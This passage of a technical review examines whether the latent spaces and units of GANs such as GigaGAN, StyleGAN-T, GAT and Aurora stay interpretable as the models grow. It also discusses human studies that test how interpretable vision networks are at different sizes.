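The choice of filters is new compared with StyleGAN2. Each layer has a bank of N filters K_i and uses a weighted average of them:

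$$K=\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_i\cdot\text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{filter}}^{T}w+b_{\text{filter}}\big)_i$$

The softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two filters and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a different prompt reverses the scores, the weights reverse too, and the layer mostly applies the other filter. The same feature channel could then respond to something quite different. In StyleGAN2, researchers could give a style channel a name such as "grey hair" partly because the filters behind it never changed. In GigaGAN, such a name might be accurate for only some prompts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

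A text-to-image generator could also neglect the prompt. Early in training, generated images have such obvious faults that the discriminator can reject them without considering the caption. GigaGAN's discriminator therefore also learns to reject images paired with the wrong captions, including real photographs. In a smaller version of GigaGAN, this training raised the score for matching the prompt from 0.235 to 0.254 and lowered FID from 23.87 to 21.66. The text gained more influence over the image, but these scores don't measure which properties z still controlled.

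#### Prompt interpolation and prompt mixing

Visual evidence suggests that z retains some control over layout when the subject changes. To interpolate between prompts, the researchers generated four images from the same z and four different prompts, then blended the text vectors and the w vectors to fill in a grid between them. The images changed smoothly across the grid, and those with the same z had similar layouts.

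Prompt mixing uses one prompt for the early layers and another for the later ones. In one example, the first half of the network received "a cube on tabletop", and the second half received a prompt that added a crochet texture. The texture appeared on the cube but not the table, and the cube kept its place and shape. The *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* project page has similar examples in which a teddy bear turns to denim or fleece, and a mansion appears in modern or Victorian style at different times of day.

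The researchers take such results as evidence that GigaGAN has a disentangled W space. The pictures suggest that early layers still control layout and later ones texture when the data is very diverse. But prompt mixing changes the word vectors along with w, and the researchers say cross-attention confines the texture to the object. To find out what W contributes, they would have to change w while keeping the word vectors fixed, then do the reverse. Their style-mixing grid is a cleaner test of W because all its images share one prompt. But that prompt describes a toy sports car, so the grid shows mixing within a narrow set of images, much like mixing two faces.

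The paper reports no scores for these edits. Its metrics, such as an FID of 9.09 on captioned photographs that GigaGAN was not trained on, measure image quality and how well images match their prompts. The researchers also show failures, including a poor image of a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. A prompt with several objects in an unusual arrangement would be a harder test of disentanglement than a prompt with one object on a table.

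#### Directions supplied by the text

*StyleGAN-T* (2023) describes another text-to-image GAN, which keeps the two sources of control further apart. Its intermediate code joins a part computed from z to a part computed from the text, w = [f(z), c]. Replacing one text vector c₀ with another, c₁, moves the code by

$$[f(z),c_1]-[f(z),c_0]=[0,\;c_1-c_0]$$

This step is the same for every z, so any pair of prompts gives a latent direction without the search or training that StyleCLIP needs. GigaGAN's mapping network mixes z with the text, so the corresponding step, M(z, t₁) − M(z, t₀), can vary with z.

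Separate coordinates do not guarantee separate effects. Subjects in StyleGAN-T's images tended to stay in the same position when z was fixed and the style part of the prompt changed, but this was only a tendency, illustrated with pictures and a video. The directions are also named after the prompts. A step from "a car" to "a red car" would show that the generator responds to the word "red", as it was trained to, but not which internal features produce the colour or whether the same features make a fire engine red.

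Newer work still usually relies on interpolation as evidence. Hyun and colleagues (2026) present smooth transitions between GAT's ImageNet images as evidence that a GAN can keep a coherent latent space as it grows. The transitions show that nearby latent codes give similar images even on diverse data. But pose, colour and background can all change together along a smooth path, so the transitions don't show whether GAT can change one without the others.

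## How model size affects what can be understood

The generators that researchers have examined most closely, such as StyleGAN2 trained on faces, are fairly small. Newer ones such as CAT-H are much larger but also differ in architecture and training data, so comparing them with StyleGAN2 can't isolate the effect of size. Greater size could make a generator easier or harder to interpret. A larger network has more units, so it may not need to pack several features into each one, but it might also learn features that people have no words for.

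### A controlled experiment

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to do roughly the following:

1. Choose one architecture and one dataset, and train generators at four or more sizes, each with several random seeds.
2. Apply the same measures to every generator, such as the disentanglement of its latent space, the side effects of edits of equal strength, and the share of units whose ablation removes the object they match.
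3. Ask people to describe the effects of directions and units without telling them which generator they come from.
4. Repeat the comparison at similar image quality, for example by taking the larger generators from an earlier point in training.

The fourth step is needed because larger generators usually make better images. Classifiers probably label clear images more reliably, so a larger generator could get a better disentanglement score even if its latent space were no better organised.

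Completeness would also depend on the number of latent coordinates, as it did in the comparison of W and S. In GAT, the mapping network widens with the rest of the model. If w widens too, from 384 coordinates in the smallest version to 1,152 in the largest, the completeness of an attribute spread evenly over ten coordinates would rise from 0.61 to 0.67.

The papers on StyleGAN2, GAT and Aurora, a text-to-image GAN with more than a billion parameters, each contain only part of this experiment.

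### StyleGAN at two sizes

The StyleGAN2 paper comes closest to a controlled comparison of model sizes. Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 with and without the extra feature channels that made its finest layers contribute more, and measured perceptual path length for both versions. They also enlarged the original StyleGAN.

| Generator | FID, smaller | FID, larger | Path length, smaller | Path length, larger |
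|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, faces | 3.31 | 2.84 | 124.5 | 145.0 |
| StyleGAN2, cars | 3.19 | 2.32 | 471.2 | 415.5 |
| StyleGAN, faces | 4.40 | 3.98 | 212.1 | 199.2 |

(These path lengths cover the whole image, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones for the face alone.)

The larger networks made better images in all three cases, but path length grew by 16% in one case and shrank by 12% and 6% in the others. More varied images could explain the longer path for faces, since recall rose from 0.449 to 0.492. But recall also rose for cars, where the path became shorter. Each network was trained only once, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

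Path length is a doubtful measure of disentanglement because it depends on image quality. Karras and colleagues found that images with low path lengths tended to have more coherent shapes. They suggest that the generator improves by stretching the regions of latent space that give good images, which squeezes the bad ones into small regions where the image changes quickly. Comparing generators with the same FID would not remove this problem, because the original StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 both had an FID of 8.53 on cats but path lengths of 924 and 387.

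A change in training had a larger effect than size. StyleGAN2 uses path length regularization, a penalty that encourages steps of equal length in W to change the image by equal amounts. This penalty reduced path length from 158.0 to 122.5 for faces and from 981.6 to 651.2 for cars. It also worsened FID for cars, from 2.83 to 3.43. Karras and colleagues suggest that less structured datasets have this trade-off between path length and FID.

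Developers who train on diverse images therefore have a reason to leave the penalty out. The essay *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned* describes an informal StyleGAN2 run on about 110 million images from several collections. Training was stable, but the samples were mostly blobs, which the essay attributes to StyleGAN2's heavy regularization. For a separate anime generator, a developer had to increase the network's capacity and disable many of the penalties. Differences between published GANs of different sizes could thus be partly due to their penalties. The essay lists an interpretable, editable latent space among the advantages of GANs but does not test whether larger GANs keep this advantage.

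### GAT at four sizes

Hyun and colleagues trained GAT at four sizes on ImageNet and kept every other setting the same except the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. These are the results after 20 epochs:

| Model | Blocks | Channels | Generator | Discriminator | Learning rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 12 | 384 | 29M | 39M | 0.0004 | 15.24 |
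| GAT-B | 12 | 768 | 117M | 105M | 0.0002 | 9.53 |
| GAT-L | 24 | 1,024 | 409M | 323M | 0.00015 | 4.60 |
| GAT-XL | 28 | 1,152 | 602M | 468M | 0.00013 | 4.02 |

The learning rate falls in proportion to the number of channels, C. To see why, take a layer with a single output, uᵀx, where x is the list of C inputs and u holds the weights. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output and η is the learning rate, one training step replaces u with u − ηgx. For the same input, the output then changes by

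$$(u-\eta g x)^{T}x-u^{T}x=-\eta g\lVert x\rVert^2\approx-\eta g\,C$$

The last step holds because GAT normalises its features, so each channel contributes about 1 to the squared length of x. At the same learning rate, GAT-XL's outputs would change three times as much per step as GAT-S's, and dividing GAT-XL's rate by three cancels this difference.

Hyun and colleagues checked the rule by swapping the learning rates of the two smaller models. GAT-S became somewhat worse at the lower rate, with an FID of 26.4 instead of 22.1 on 5,000 images. GAT-B failed to train properly at the higher rate, and its FID rose from 15.6 to 56.7. Researchers who compared models of different sizes at one learning rate could easily mistake the effects of failed training for an effect of size on interpretability.

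The GAT models still differ in more than one respect. Only the channels increase between GAT-S and GAT-B, while the later steps add blocks as well, and the discriminator grows every time. Parameter count is not a complete measure of size either. When Hyun and colleagues divided the image into larger patches, the number of parameters stayed the same, but the network did less computation and FID was worse. Across the four models, they fitted the relation

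$$\text{FID}\approx 3.52\times10^{5}\cdot F^{-0.456}$$

where F is the total computation used in training, in billions of operations. Doubling the computation would lower FID by about 27%. The fit uses only one point per model.

Enlarging either GAT's generator or its discriminator improved FID, but enlarging the discriminator helped more, perhaps because the generator learns only from the discriminator's feedback. A larger discriminator might therefore change what a generator represents even if the generator stays the same size, so a controlled experiment should vary the two networks separately. The advantage of enlarging the discriminator may be specific to GAT, since CAT-H later reached a better FID with a much smaller discriminator.

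#### Do the old editing methods still work?

Hyun and colleagues applied GANSpace and StyleCLIP to GAT and concluded that both transfer cleanly. In their GANSpace examples, moving along the first two principal components of W zoomed the picture smoothly. In their StyleCLIP examples, the edited images matched the text prompts.

These examples include no scores for side effects and no comparison between model sizes. Zooming is also an easy test to pass. In Voynov and Babenko's study of BigGAN, most of the random directions that people could interpret were zooms. A harder test would be whether GAT can change a dog's pose without changing its breed. The four models would suit this test because they share a dataset and a training method.

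### Aurora's experts

A network can also grow by adding parts that it uses only some of the time, a design called a mixture of experts. *Exploring Sparse MoE in GANs for Text-conditioned Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this design in Aurora, which has 1.16 billion parameters and generates 64×64 images from text that a separate network then enlarges. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented a later version under the same title at CVPR, a computer vision conference, with their own upsampler for 512×512 images.

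Aurora's blocks combine convolutions with attention. The last stage of the attention part is a small feedforward network (FFN), which processes each position of the feature map by itself. Aurora has several such networks, the experts, and a router picks one for each position k:

$$f_{\text{out}}^{(k)}=f^{(k)}+\text{FFN}_j\big(f^{(k)}\big),\qquad j=\text{Router}\big(f^{(k)},\,w\big)$$

Here f is the list of features at that position, and w combines the latent code with a summary of the prompt. The supplement to the CVPR version of *Exploring Sparse MoE in GANs for Text-conditioned Image Synthesis* lists 4 experts at a resolution of 8×8, 8 at 16×16, and 12 each at 32×32 and 64×64. Only one expert runs at each position, so more experts add parameters but hardly any computation.

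In principle, this routing could help with interpretation. To explain the features at one position, a researcher could ignore the experts that the router did not select. The router's selections also provide a map of the image without extra computation. Zhu and colleagues coloured each position by its expert and found that, at every resolution, positions showing similar visual concepts tended to share an expert.

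These maps don't show that each expert has a meaning people could name. The router chooses an expert largely from the features at a position, so positions with similar features will usually go to the same expert, whatever those features represent. Choosing one of 12 experts also conveys at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of information, far too little to distinguish everything a prompt can mention.

Training also adds a loss that spreads the work evenly, which discourages experts from specialising. If 12 experts shared the positions equally, each would process about 8.3% of them. Sky that covered 20% of all positions would then need at least three experts, and wheels that covered 0.5% would have to share an expert with other things. Because the router also uses w, an expert that processes fur in one image might process grass in another.

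Researchers could test the experts much as *GAN Dissection* tested units, by measuring the overlap between the positions routed to each expert and a segmentation of the image. They could then send the positions that show a dog to a different expert and see whether the dog disappears. Zhu and colleagues did neither, so it is unclear whether routing makes Aurora easier to understand than a GAN without experts.

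#### Smooth and abrupt interpolation

In the 2023 version of Aurora, blending two prompts changed the image smoothly, but blending two latent codes for the same prompt, in either Z or W, produced images that looked almost randomly sampled. Zhu and colleagues suggested that this may have happened because they had not used path length regularization, and because attention to the prompt's individual words may have influenced the image more than w did.

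The supplement to the 2025 version shows smooth transitions in W, so a text-to-image GAN of this kind can have a smooth latent space. The earlier failure therefore probably came from details of the design or training. Smooth interpolations in one large GAN, such as GAT-XL, are also weak evidence about what happens to GANs in general as they grow.

### A generator with eight billion parameters

Much larger generators exist, but they are trained adversarially only in the last stage. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose generator and discriminator each have 8 billion parameters. The generator turns a text prompt and random noise into a two-second 1280×720 video in one step.

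The generator and discriminator both started as copies of a video diffusion model with 36 transformer blocks. Lin and colleagues first trained the generator to imitate the diffusion model's output in one step, which gave blurry results. They then trained both networks adversarially against real data, for 350 updates on images and 300 on videos. Most of the generator's features probably formed during the diffusion training, as they seem to have in SDXL Turbo. The generator's random input is a grid of noise as large as the compressed video, so it has no counterpart to GAT's 64-number latent code.

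Lin and colleagues tested how the image version responds to changes in this noise by blending one noise sample into another. They compared the results with those of the original diffusion model, which uses 25 steps. The diffusion model switched abruptly from one kind of picture to another, while the one-step generator's images changed more gradually and often had a faulty structure partway through.

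Here the faults appeared in the smooth transitions, which in most GAN papers are a sign of a well-organised latent space. Real images don't vary continuously in every respect. For example, a picture can contain one dog or two, but no realistic image lies halfway between them, so a generator that moves smoothly from one to the other has to produce some broken images on the way.

Lin and colleagues suspect that one pass through the network lacks the capacity for sharp switches. Suppose a pass can enlarge a small difference between two inputs by a factor of at most 1.5. Twenty-five passes in a row could enlarge it about 25,000 times, enough for a tiny change in the noise to decide between one dog and two.

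Their user study offers some support. For each pair of videos, people chose the one with better structure or expressed no preference. A model's score is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. Against the 25-step model, the adversarially trained model scored −38.5% with one pass and −31.3% with two, so the second pass helped but much of the deficit remained. The study did not compare generators of different sizes, but it suggests that a network with billions of parameters can still be limited by how much it can do in a single pass.

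### Tests of image-analysis networks

More direct evidence about size comes from networks that analyse images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could predict what activates a unit. They had reason to expect better results from larger models, because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's and networks with more units have less need for superposition.

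One study compared nine networks with between 6.8 and 89 million parameters, and tested about 84 randomly chosen units from each. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then said which of two new images activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. The main analysis used 76,000 responses.

People were right about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were photographs. No network was significantly easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and one of the oldest. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no clear difference either.

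Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images were the most extreme cases available. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead drew them from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply in both networks they retested. People had mostly learned what a unit's strongest activations look like, and little about its more ordinary behaviour.

An unchanged average could also hide opposite trends. In Dravid and colleagues' later study, neurons that several networks shared were easier to interpret in larger networks, while the others were harder. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower on computed measures of interpretability, which were checked against human judgments. Vision transformers usually scored lower too, so architecture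 may matter as much as size.

#### A fairer test

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the 2023 test. If all nine weakly activating images show corn, a participant can rule out a new picture of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a transformer. ResNet-50 had the higher original score, 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 scored further above its baseline.

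In their own test, which dropped the pair of images, participants studied examples of a feature with heat maps showing where it was active, then clicked where they expected to find it in a new image. A score of 50 means that the feature's activation at that place was average. Other participants described the feature in words, and a language model measured how similar their descriptions were. Using sparse autoencoders to find the features avoided the assumption that each unit has one meaning.

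| Network | Training | Finding the feature | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 |

ViT-S and ViT-B are the only pair that differ mainly in size, and the larger, ViT-B, did better on both measures. They scored almost the same on a third measure, how well the descriptions fitted the images (0.274 and 0.273). This is only slight evidence that size helps, because it comes from one pair and ViT-B's autoencoder also had twice as many features.

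The last four networks are general-purpose models of about the same size as ViT-B, and all of them scored lower than ViT-B on all three measures. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, because neither accuracy on ImageNet nor skill at outlining objects significantly predicted any of their interpretability scores. But six networks are too few for a strong test, and these correlations were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, which would also fit a moderate trade-off. Correlations with a third benchmark, for grouping the parts of an object, were close to zero.

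A better predictor was locality, meaning how strongly a feature concentrates on a small part of the image. For a heat map x with n pixels, their measure is

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the even map (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0, the map (3, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.74 and the map (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1. Across the six networks, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with people's success at finding features and 0.82 with the agreement between their descriptions.

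### Why generators may be different

The largest network in the 2023 tests had 89 million parameters, fewer than GAT-B's generator. Most of the networks in the 2026 tests were the size of ViT-B, and Colin and colleagues say that larger models might give different results. Neither study tested networks as large as GAT-XL, let alone the video generator.

Generators also have to represent details that a classifier can discard once it has recognised an object, such as the exact position of a cat's whisker. Many of the units added to a larger generator might therefore handle fine detail, and people could find these units hard to name even if the units for objects had become clearer. The 2026 tests also examined only the last layer or so of each network. Bau and colleagues found that units for objects are common there in a classifier, but that a generator's late layers mostly contain units for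 colours and edges.

The human tests also differ from most GAN research, which studies how the image changes when someone changes a direction or unit. The tests measured whether people could predict when or where a feature is active. A larger generator could have units that are hard to describe and a latent space that is still easy to edit. In StyleGAN2's W space, for example, single coordinates are poorly disentangled, but many directions give useful edits.

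The results may apply more directly to discriminators than to generators, because discriminators analyse images. GAT trains its discriminator's features to be more like DINOv2's, and this improved FID considerably. But in Colin and colleagues' test, people had more trouble locating DINOv2's features than those of any other network. The training that improved GAT's images may therefore also have given its discriminator features that are hard to interpret, though nobody seems to have run this test on it.
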